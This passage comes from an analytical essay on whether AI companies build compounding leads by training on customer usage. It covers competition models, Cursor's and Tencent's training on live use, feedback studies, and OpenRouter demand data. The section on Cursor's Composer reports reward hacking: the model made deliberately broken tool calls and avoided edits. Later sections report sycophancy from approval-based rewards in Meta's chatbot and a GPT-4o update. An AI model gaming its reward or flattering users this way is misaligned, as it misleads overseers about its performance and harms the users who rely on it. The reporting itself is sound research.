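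This makes learning risky, because a firm that tries unfamiliar options will serve some users badly and may lose the users it needs to learn from. In one set of simulations, where many options were either very good or very bad, both firms had 20 practice rounds before they competed for 2,000 users. One used Thompson sampling, a method that explores efficiently and does best in the long run if the firm has no competitor. The other was "greedy" and always chose the option that had looked best so far. The greedy firm won 69% of the users. After an average of only 68 users, all the rest chose the same firm. Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral", in which a firm with fewer users learns less, performs worse and soon has no users at all.

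With 250 practice rounds instead of 20, the result reversed, and the firm that explored won 72%.

The latecomer did much worse when its rival had a head start. When one firm served 200 users before the other arrived, the entrant won between 0.3% and 36% of later users, depending on the methods the two firms used. It did worst when both firms explored efficiently, since the incumbent had then made the best use of its time alone. Aridor and colleagues also separated the incumbent's extra data from its established reputation. When both firms explored efficiently, either advantage was enough to keep nearly all later users from the entrant, which won about 1% if the incumbent kept only its data and 2% if it kept only its reputation.

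They use these results to argue against economists who infer from diminishing returns that data feedback must be weak. These economists measure how much a firm learns from a given amount of data, but in a competitive market a firm's performance also determines how much data it will get. The small model leads to the same objection through different reasoning.

When 10% of users picked a firm at random, the firm that explored had 43% of the market after 2,000 users, 66% after 5,000 and 76% after 10,000. Without these users, its share stayed at about 30%. The random users kept the firm going until what it had learned began to attract others. People who use several AI products at once (economists call this multi-homing) might do the same for a struggling AI company, as might customers who choose it for its price or because their employer already has a contract.

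AI companies also have safer ways to explore than the simulated firms did. They can try a new version on test problems or paid testers before any customer sees it, so one bad experiment needn't start a death spiral. The simulations are more relevant to skills that a model can learn only with real customers, and Reed thinks such skills are common.

### Users who want different things

All the simulated users wanted the same thing. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021) let users differ and found that competing models specialised. They started several copies of a learning program with a few random examples each, then sent them a stream of users. Each user was more likely to pick a program that would get their case right than one that would get it wrong. The chosen program could then train on that case.

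When users chose at random, the programs all became about equally good at everything. When users were very good at picking the right program, four small neural networks learning to recognise five hand gestures came to specialise in different gestures. Each became good at one or two and did poorly on the rest. In another experiment, on data about adults' incomes, one program came to specialise in men and another in women. This specialisation was unplanned and arose because a program that happened to start slightly better with one group attracted more of that group and learned more about it.

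This looks like Sutskever's prediction that companies will occupy separate niches. Each niche has its own feedback loop and leader, and the loops can all have a gain above 1 without one company taking over.

A specialised program, which has learned from only some users, does worse on the population as a whole, and this would hurt a company that later wanted to expand. In the worst case that Ginart and colleagues analyse, four competing programs have on average at least 1.6 times the error of a single program that gets all the data. Users may still be better off with several programs if they can tell which one suits them. With one simple learning method, users of the gesture programs did best when there were 16 competitors. With more than that, each program had too little data to learn from.

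*When does quality beat data?* (Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel, 2026) also models users with different tastes, but one firm often ends up with the whole market. In this model, every user's data improves the product equally for everyone, so a firm that is popular with one group becomes more attractive to all the others. In the gesture experiment, by contrast, learning about one gesture didn't make a program good at the others.

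For language models, much depends on whether practice in one kind of work improves performance in another. If litigation experience makes a model better only at litigation, several companies could each lead in a different kind of work. If it makes the model better at most office work, the niches merge into one large market. Prüfer and Schottmüller describe an intermediate case, a "domino effect" in which a firm that dominates one market uses its data to enter a related market, comes to dominate that one too, and moves on to the next.

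### How long old data lasts

Halaburda and colleagues consider an incumbent with a stock of data and an entrant with a better basic product. Both are free. Data stays with a firm after its users leave, but it loses some of its value every period. The incumbent gains ground if the value that users get from each unit of data is above

(*v* − 1)/*D*₀ + *θ*(1 − *γ*),

and the entrant gains ground if it is below. Here *v* − 1 is the entrant's advantage in basic quality, *D*₀ is the incumbent's initial data, *θ* is the strength of users' tastes for one product or the other and *γ* is the fraction of data's value that survives each period. (This *γ* has nothing to do with Prüfer and Schottmüller's.)

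In one of their examples, the entrant's quality advantage is 0.1, the incumbent's initial data is 0.5, half the value of data survives each period and *θ* is 1. The threshold is then 0.7. If the value of data is 0.65, their equations give the entrant 41% of users in its first period, then 44%, 49% and 56%, and soon everyone. If it is 0.75, the entrant gets 32.5%, then 25%, 10% and nothing. A small difference in how useful data is decides which firm takes the market:

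| Value of data to users | Long-run outcome in this example |
|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Both firms survive, and the entrant is larger |
| 0.45 to 0.7 | The entrant takes the whole market |
| 0.7 to 1 | The incumbent takes the whole market |

An incumbent with a majority of users can therefore still lose its lead, even when feedback is strong. In the small model, too, when the loop gain is 1.2, an incumbent with 70% of the market would slowly lose it to a rival whose better research alone would earn it 55%.

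Strong tastes help the entrant in close contests around the threshold. At that point, its users are the minority who like its product best, and the stronger their tastes, the more data the incumbent needs to lure them away.

In Halaburda and colleagues' formula, the incumbent benefits when data keeps its value longer. If the two products start out equally good, the formula reduces to a loop gain equal to the value of data divided by *θ*(1 − *γ*). Raising the fraction of data's value that survives each period from 50% to 80% would multiply this gain by 2.5. In the small model, keeping old data makes the lead change more slowly but leaves the threshold at 1, because quality depends on the *ratio* between the firms' data. Halaburda and colleagues instead give every additional unit of data the same value. If returns diminish, a large stock of old data is less of an advantage than their formula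 implies.

Halaburda and colleagues also find that more valuable data strengthens the incumbent, which disagrees with Hagiu and Wright. In the version of their paper published in 2023, Hagiu and Wright found that making new data more valuable reduces the incumbent's advantage if both firms are still on the rising part of their learning curves. Halaburda and colleagues attribute the difference to their assumption that users have varied tastes, whereas Hagiu and Wright assume identical customers who all go to one firm.

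That is probably not the whole explanation. In Halaburda and colleagues' model, an increase in the value of data also applies to what the incumbent collected before the entrant arrived, whereas Hagiu and Wright's result is about new data only. Hagiu and Wright's formula can handle either change, and the two have opposite effects even with the same customers. In the earlier example, the entrant needed a basic product that was 2.8 units better. Doubling the value of all data raises this to 5.6 units, but doubling only the value of data that the firms collect from now on lowers it to 0.6, because the entrant has more left to learn.

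Continual learning might raise the value of new data more than that of old data, because a model would learn from its own work as it happened, while a company's old records come from earlier models. Companies with few users might then have a chance to catch up, if they got the technology at about the same time as the leader and could afford to attract customers with low prices.

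## How use is turned into training, and what it has gained

The argument for a compounding lead starts from the claim that a company can turn use into training, which was only an assumption in the small model of the loop. The best evidence for it comes from programming tools, which can record what people do with each suggestion.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, began training on live use with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it was handling over 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described it in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The rewards depended on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Cursor released new versions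 frequently, so the training data came from the model being trained (it stayed "on-policy").

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from dropping suggestions they would have rejected. That makes the tool less annoying, but it doesn't show that Tab writes better code.

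Cursor then applied the method to Composer, an agent that works on whole tasks, editing files and running commands as it goes. Models like Composer learn mainly in simulated coding environments. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person who gives the instructions and judges the result. Their "real-time RL" trains on real sessions instead:

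1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to programmers who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. Software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts the model's weights toward behaviour that earned higher rewards.
4. The new version goes through automatic tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
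5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day and keep its data on-policy or nearly so. But Jackson and colleagues found the signal noisy and needed large batches of data to make progress. A tool with very few users might therefore gain almost nothing from this method, which would place it on the flat early part of Hagiu and Wright's S-shaped learning curve.

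Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles they took. A 2% improvement would be remarkable in a day but not in three months.

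Training on usage can lead to reward hacking. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally threw away any example in which the call was invalid. A broken call could therefore never earn a bad reward, so Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are sometimes appropriate, but the reward function gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and start editing, so its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the function.

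Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also easier to catch. In a simulation, they say, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will notice. This is plausible, but in the second case Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and a company that relied on the reward alone might have missed it.

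Most people who use Composer respond to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents take on longer tasks and report back only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

### Learning from the code that people keep

Tencent's system Echo trains a model without a reward, by having it imitate the code that programmers finally leave in place. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on code completion in CodeBuddy, a Tencent product that suggests code at the cursor.

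When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, Echo records the code immediately before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between those two sections as the programmer accepts the suggestion, changes it or types something else. Once the programmer moves to another file or alters the surrounding code, Echo treats whatever is now between them as the answer the model should have given.

That answer is often too long, because the programmer may have gone on to write several more lines. A larger model cuts it to the next logical step. Another model discards samples that contain errors, passwords or malicious code. Dong and colleagues included one sample in which the right suggestion was nothing for every ten that contained code. When they included too many of these empty samples, the model made too few suggestions.

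Dong and colleagues compared Echo with a version trained on conventional human-written data. Over five months, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it was 25.01% with the conventional model and 37.55% with Echo. Outside users' acceptance rate was higher with Echo in every programming language reported separately, with the largest gain in Python, from 24.80% to 41.78%.

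The result for outside users is good evidence of across-user learning, because corrections from one company's programmers improved the product for people who worked on different projects and wrote code in different styles. Both the first premise and a data network effect require this kind of pooling.

As with Tab, some of the gain probably came from suggesting less. Inside Tencent, in relative terms, the acceptance rate rose by 39%, but the share of all code that came from the model rose by only 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The model most likely made fewer or shorter suggestions. But programmers took a larger share of their code from it, so it must also have become more useful.

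There is weaker evidence that Tencent gained from the volume of use. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day in total. The main training runs used a fixed set of 50,000 samples, less than 2% of one day's requests. One stretch of typing can trigger many requests, so each day certainly produced fewer than 2.7 million usable samples. But a product with far fewer users could probably have collected 50,000 in a few weeks.

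Over the five months, Dong and colleagues also kept improving how Echo extracted, trimmed, checked and mixed its samples, so the steady rise in acceptance reflects better engineering as well as the value of usage data. A competitor with the same data and a cruder pipeline would have gained less.

They tested the effect of volume separately by training on between 30,000 and 200,000 samples. Scores improved as the data grew and showed no clear sign of levelling off, apart from a few outliers that they blame on unstable training. They conclude that usage data is an "inexhaustible data engine", but the test can't support that. It covered only Python, because they were short of computing power. It was also run offline and scored with BLEU, which measures how much of the model's text overlaps with a reference answer, so a correct suggestion in different words would score badly. The largest training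 set equalled only about 7% of a day's requests, so the test gives little evidence of what happens after months of collection.

Dong and colleagues also claim that products like CodeBuddy build a "strategic moat", because a model that handles a company's unusual code attracts more users, whose corrections improve it further. Their experiment supports the claim that corrections improve the model, but they don't report whether higher acceptance brought in more users. They acknowledge that the code people keep isn't always good. A programmer in a hurry may leave in a temporary workaround, which the model will then learn to recommend.

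GitHub reports similar gains for Copilot, another coding assistant. In *The road to better completions*, it says that developer feedback has driven work on its custom completion models, that the acceptance rate rose by 12%, and that the number of characters programmers accepted and then kept rose by 20%.

### Ordinary conversations

Chatbot users rarely leave a finished product that shows what the answer should have been, so researchers have to work from what users write next. Many researchers use WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs.

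Estimates of how many follow-up messages contain feedback depend on what counts as feedback. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found explicit feedback in 18% of them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also counted attempts to refine or clarify a request, and its figures put the share at about 38%. In both papers, only 1% to 2% of follow-ups contained praise.

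Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had a small model rewrite answers that users had found unsatisfactory, giving it each user's next message as context. They then trained the model to prefer the rewritten answers to the originals. To test it, they had a stronger model simulate how particular users would compare the small model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The small model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards.

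Most of that improvement didn't depend on users' feedback on the answers. When the model rewrote its answers from scratch, without seeing the feedback, it still reached 46.3%. Practice on real requests, with a filter to keep the better rewrites, accounted for about 14 of the 19.5 points gained, and the feedback added fewer than six.

Training on feedback raised the main user-based score by 23.4 points with the filter, but by only 2.5 points without it. The filter relied on a reward model, a program trained on other data to score answers by what people prefer. So a company needs a fairly good way to recognise a good answer before it can benefit from messy conversations.

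Jin and colleagues also reported better reasoning. Average scores on four difficult tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8% after training on conversations about mathematics. But the users in these conversations were simulated, and they could point to the mistaken step because human annotators had marked it. Real users who ask for help with a problem often can't tell where the answer went wrong.

Peng and colleagues used feedback in users' follow-up messages to train a reward model. They had a language model sort the messages by how satisfied the user seemed, discarded the ambiguous ones and trained on the remaining 186,000 examples. Old conversations are off-policy for any newer model, meaning that a different model wrote the answers in them. The reward model solves this problem because it can score fresh answers from whatever model is in training.

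A Llama model with eight billion parameters improved much more when it produced new answers throughout training than when it learned from answers it had written beforehand. Its average on six tests was 58.1 before training. The average rose to 58.6 with the prewritten answers, and to 62.6 with new answers scored by the reward model trained on usage feedback. A conventional reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, raised it to 60.4 under the same conditions. Usage feedback therefore did slightly better than conventional data, but Peng and colleagues also built their reward model on a newer base model, which may explain some of the gap.

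More users helped in both studies, even when the amount of data stayed the same. Peng and colleagues got better reward models from data with ten times as many contributors. Jin and colleagues' model improved more when trained on conversations from 1,268 people than on a similar amount of conversation from ten. A company with many ordinary customers may therefore learn more than one with a few heavy users. But almost any commercial product can attract 1,268 users.

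The conversations also contain misleading feedback, and even a small amount can do a lot of damage. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of their data. The smaller of their two reward models rated a proper refusal as the better answer 90.4% of the time with these corrections, but only 28.5% of the time without them.

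Liu and colleagues trained small models on answers that a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, had rewritten either with or without access to the user's complaint. On a test of 80 short questions, using the complaint helped in three of four comparisons. On a test with longer and more complex requests, it lowered the score in all four, at worst from 51.7 to 31.8.

One possible explanation is that people who write complex requests have already said what they want, so training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it worse at following stated ones. The result is some evidence against the claim that models learn more from harder work, but the experiment used small models and general chat. A programmer's correction to a failing program contains more exact information than a complaint about an essay.

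### When people approve of the wrong thing

Meta tried training a chatbot to get more heart emojis from its users. People who talk to Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, but they do so for only about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave.

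They then added this prediction to the rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested the new models on real users. When hearts had a small weight, users gave 9.7% more hearts, while the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a larger weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%.

The model became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also said goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the larger weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking.

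Hearts still have some commercial value. Han and colleagues found that people who gave them at a higher rate on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a feedback loop could increase a chatbot's popularity and market share without making it more capable. Patel, by contrast, describes a model that keeps getting smarter.

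OpenAI met a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained its models with rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' approval. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Its answers flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

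OpenAI's automatic tests had generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the view of some expert testers, who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and completed the release on 25 April. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it partly measured the same thing as the reward. If training teaches a model to please people, a test of whether they are pleased won't reveal the problem. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, which is harder to raise through flattery.

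The ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on OpenAI's community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give expert testers more influence. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. In May 2025 OpenAI still described these ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

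Both companies had people who could look at the new model and decide that something was wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens without such people. In 127 runs, a small model worked on simulated tasks by day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Most runs were set in an online shop, where the model had to find and buy what a customer wanted.

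When the judge was given the true result, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work after receiving the customer's reaction, its average score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and was back at its starting level by the fourteenth. It ended at 5, averaged over five runs that each lasted a simulated year.

Kongsilp then had a separate model judge success from customers' reactions. One version mistook politeness for approval. If a customer who had received nothing said "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, it could record a success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night, each having learned from one to three such failures. A stricter version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs did nearly as well as the runs given the true result,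 but by day 60 they had lost most of their gains. Hardly any of their lessons were wrong, and Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded.

Across 97 of the shop runs, those that learned from a larger share of failed attempts ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night is better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. Among 20 runs that relied on a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below.

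Larger companies have some protection against this. With enough data, random misunderstandings should largely cancel out. Kongsilp's models were tiny, and some learned from only a few attempts each night, so a single mistake could dominate. Cursor averages over billions of tokens and also tests every version before release.

Users' mistakes won't cancel out, however many users there are, if most of them share the same blind spot. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, the model handled customer service for an airline and a shop, and the simulated customers couldn't see whether it had made the right changes in the company's database. Many sincerely thanked it for work it had got wrong. The judge understood them correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger of the two models tested fell from completing 23% of tasks to 4%.

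Users may often be unable to judge harder work. Most people can tell from the ticket whether an assistant has booked the wrong flight, but few can check a long legal analysis. If users can't judge the work, giving more of it to the best model won't improve that model much, unless its maker can find out later how the work turned out. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking.

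Even accurate feedback can make a model's abilities more uneven. When Kongsilp's larger customer-service model learned only from true successes, its overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it already succeeded most often. It seemed to improve slightly at those tasks but got much worse at telephone support, for which it had no training examples. This result is tentative because there were only three runs and the tests were small.

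### Taking the problems without the verdicts

A company can also learn from its customers' problems without trusting their opinion of the answers. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, does this with an assistant that answers merchants' questions about their stores. A merchant might ask which products are nearly out of stock, and the assistant writes and runs a database query to find out.

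Shopify first has product experts agree on what a good answer looks like and score a sample of conversations. It then adjusts a judge model until the model's scores match the experts' about as closely as the experts' scores match each other. Shopify uses the judge to find failures in anonymised conversations. Several leading AI models criticise each failure, and another model combines their criticisms into a hint. The assistant then tries the conversation again with the hint. New attempts that pass the judge become training material, and human experts correct the rest.

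The process runs daily. A smaller model is trained to imitate the successful attempts, then trained by RL with the judge's scores as rewards. Shopify says this model now gives better answers than the leading models the company started with. It estimates that serving the assistant could cost about $1 million a year instead of $27 million.

Shopify uses the same judge to reward the model and to measure its progress, so reward hacking could inflate any claim about quality. Shopify's main protection is checking whether the judge's scores would have predicted the results of past A/B tests. It also makes the assistant worse in one respect to see whether the corresponding score falls.

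Cursor's larger training runs also rely on customers more for tasks than for judgments of the model's work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 further on code, then used large-scale RL in simulated programming sessions. The mix of tasks reflected the most common ways people use the product. Cursor rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice, and gave further rewards for style and communication.

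Cursor had good reason to build tasks that resemble real requests. On CursorBench, which comes from its own engineers' sessions, the typical request is 390 characters long, but the reference solution changes 181 lines of code. In two widely used public tests, the typical description is at least three times as long and the solution changes 7 to 10 lines. A company that had only the public tests would train its model on problems far smaller and more clearly explained than programmers' real requests.

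This kind of knowledge probably requires much less usage than a reward signal. A few thousand sessions may be enough to show that programmers write short, vague requests about large bodies of code, whereas real-time RL needs billions of tokens for each update. Shopify's failures are a longer-lasting source of training data, because merchants keep bringing new ones. But the leading models Shopify used at first also helped repair those failures, and so helped train the model that replaced them.

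## Whether the best model gets the hardest work and learns most from it

Cursor, Tencent and Shopify learned from customers they already had. Such learning widens a lead only if a better model also attracts more use, or use from which it can learn more. The most detailed evidence on this comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and switch between them by changing the model name in their code.

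### How closely users follow quality

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly OpenRouter data to estimate how demand for a model depends on its capability and price. They combined many benchmark scores into one scale, whose unit is the standard deviation among paid models. One unit is about as much as the average model in use improved in a year. With price, speed and several other features held equal, a model one unit better got about fifteen times as much use.

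Zhang and colleagues' figure of 2.74 gives an estimate of *b*, which measures how strongly users react to quality in the small model of the loop. Without task sorting or leakage, the loop gain is *ab*, so it exceeds 1 if *a* is above 0.36. For that to happen, having twice as much data as a rival would have to make a company's next model a quarter of a unit better (0.36 × ln 2), or about three months of progress. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate the effect of data on capability, so we can't tell from their results whether any company meets this condition.

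Users care much more about quality in some kinds of work than in others. The same one-unit advantage multiplied a model's use by about 20 in programming, by less than 2 in trivia and by roughly 5 to 9 in the other categories. The company with the best trivia model would gain few users from its lead, so its feedback loop would be weak unless it learned a great deal from each user.

Developers also take time to switch models because they have to test a new one on their own work. About half of the extra use that a better model attracts comes within five and a half weeks, so a company whose lead lasts only a month would get less than half of it.

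OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to switch than most. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use the AI companies' own chat apps, so *b* is likely to be lower for the whole market. Even on OpenRouter, it fell from 3.19 to 2.56 after May 2025, as traffic concentrated on a few leading models that differed little in capability.

It also matters whether customers who switch models go to another company. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took usage mainly from older Sonnets, which leaves the feedback with Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues followed leading models for a year and attributed about four-fifths of the share they lost to newer models from other companies. Both results can be right, because Demirer and colleagues looked at the period around each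 release, while dozens of new rivals appear over a leading model's life. The portion of the loss that Zhang and colleagues attribute to a company's own newer models also depends on their assumptions, rising from 14% to about a third if they allow for customers who prefer to stay with one supplier.

### Price, habit and automatic choice

A lead in quality attracts less use if people choose on price. Estimates of how much price matters vary widely because they compare different things. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But better models tend to cost more, which hides some of the effect of price. Zhang and colleagues accounted for differences in capability, and their estimate implies about 7% more use for the same price difference. When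 Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling access to the same model, the increase was slightly above 10%.

Customers care about price when two products are equivalent, but they seldom treat two models as equivalent. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet handled less than 30% of the tokens. Fradkin (2025) reports in *Demand for LLMs* that in early 2025 developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more than twice as much and scored 60% on a coding test where Gemini scored 73%. Google was limiting use of Gemini for part of that time. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or that it had a stronger brand or worked better with particular coding tools. Only the first of these explanations would mean that users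 were choosing the better model.

Habit probably matters too. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. People who started later left much sooner. They argue that the first model to solve a customer's problem keeps that customer even after other models catch up. However, they count anyone who came back at all as still using the model, so some of these users may have moved most of their work elsewhere.

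Many firms use more than one model, but few divide their work evenly. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud that used several models in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still concentrated over 90% of their use on one model, so they seem to have been trying out alternatives more than relying on them. Some may have had only one supplier, because a firm's models could all come from OpenAI.

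A firm that uses a tenth of its work to test rival models will notice when one of them becomes better, but until then it gives those rivals little to learn from. Even that small amount may be important. In simulations by Aridor and colleagues, having 10% of users choose at random was enough to rescue a firm with the better long-term method.

Sometimes software chooses the model. Nadella told Patel that one of his favourite settings in GitHub Copilot is "auto", which picks a model to suit each request. Such a router could respond to quality faster than a person, since people have habits and the router's owner can compare results across many customers. Zhang and colleagues' data don't show this yet. A new leading model took about three weeks to reach its peak share in coding applications, but seven weeks in "gateways", which route requests on behalf of others. However, their comparison included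 only a few gateways, and some may just pass on their customers' choices.

The owner of a router also has its own interests. Cursor, for example, trains Composer on sessions from its Auto setting, so its choice of model for customers also determines which model learns from them.

### Who gets the difficult work

Different companies' models do very different work on OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues describe these patterns for 2025:

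| Developer | What people used its models for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% programming and technology |
| xAI | Often over 80% programming, until free access in November brought more casual use |
| OpenAI | 29% programming and 29% technology by late 2025 |
| Qwen | 40% to 60% programming |
| Google | A broad mix, with programming down to about 18% by late 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Often over two-thirds role-play, chat and entertainment |

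Anthropic also received more than 60% of the spending on programming for most of the period. Demirer and colleagues found that people use models close to the best available for programming, and considerably weaker ones for role-play and translation. This fits the claim that harder work goes to better models. But people also used Qwen's much cheaper open-weight models largely for programming, so a model can be used heavily for programming without being one of the best.

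Requests in the same category can also differ in difficulty. Correcting a typo on a web page and rebuilding a bank's payment system both count as programming. OpenRouter's classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, and Aubakirova and colleagues never saw the prompts. They found that programming requests often exceed 20,000 tokens, far more than other requests, but a long request may only mean that a customer pasted in a lot of code.

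In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that people used Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks on Claude.ai and 12% of tutors' tasks. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that workers typically earn for a task, and by 2.8 points among customers of the API, the interface that connects Claude to other software. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus served 54% of sessions in its programming agent, Claude Code, but 10% of conversations in chat and its Cowork agent.

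People therefore tend to save the better model for more valuable work, at least when they can choose between the two in the same product. The effect of wages is modest. On Claude.ai, a task that pays $50 an hour more would have an Opus share only 7.5 percentage points higher. Wages are also only a rough guide to how demanding a task is. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

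A bigger problem is that Anthropic makes both Opus and the cheaper models, so this sorting gives it no advantage over OpenAI or Google. To estimate *k*, the strength of task sorting in the small model, someone would have to compare the difficulty of the tasks that the same customers send to competing companies.

### What a model learns from a hard task

In RL with pass-or-fail rewards, a model learns from a hard task only if it sometimes succeeds. A common method called GRPO has the model attempt each task several times, then adjusts it toward the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the task.

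Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a task can teach by the variance of the reward. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at a success rate of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. (Bae and colleagues present a formula based on this as a lower bound on the distance between the current model and the ideal one. Strictly, it is an approximation that works when training keeps the model close to where it started.)

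Suppose the leading coding assistant fixes a certain kind of bug 40% of the time and its rival fixes it 5% of the time. If *p* is the success rate, the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.24 for the leader and 0.0475 for the rival, so the leader gets about five times as strong a signal. With 16 attempts per task, the number in Bae and colleagues' experiments, the rival would fail every attempt on 44% of these bugs and learn nothing from them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of GRPO, finds that learning speed depends on *p*(1 − *p*) to the power of 1.5, which would mean the leader learns about eleven times as fast.

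Experiments support the general idea. Bae and colleagues trained small models on mathematics and left out problems that were too easy or too hard for them. Average scores on five tests rose by just over 4%, and the models overtook those trained the ordinary way in less than half as many updates. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers kept raising the difficulty of its tasks as it improved. When progress stalled, they usually traced this to tasks that were too easy or effectively impossible, or to faulty checks.

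A model learns most from tasks at the edge of its own ability, so harder tasks don't teach every model more. If the leader fixes an easier kind of bug 95% of the time and the rival fixes it 60% of the time, the rival gets five times as strong a signal as the leader. Sorting tasks between the models could therefore suit both companies by giving each model work at about the right level.

The leader's advantage on the harder bug is also temporary. If both models train on it equally, and learn at the speeds that *Rate or Fate?* implies, their success rates change like this:

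| Stage of training | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Leader reaches 80% | 80% | 13% | 67 points |
| Rival reaches 40% | 93% | 40% | 53 points |
| Rival reaches 95% | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

The gap nearly doubles, then almost disappears, because once the leader can fix this kind of bug reliably, it has little left to learn from such bugs. To stay well ahead, it needs a steady supply of new kinds of difficult work, which users would provide if they kept bringing it their hardest problems.

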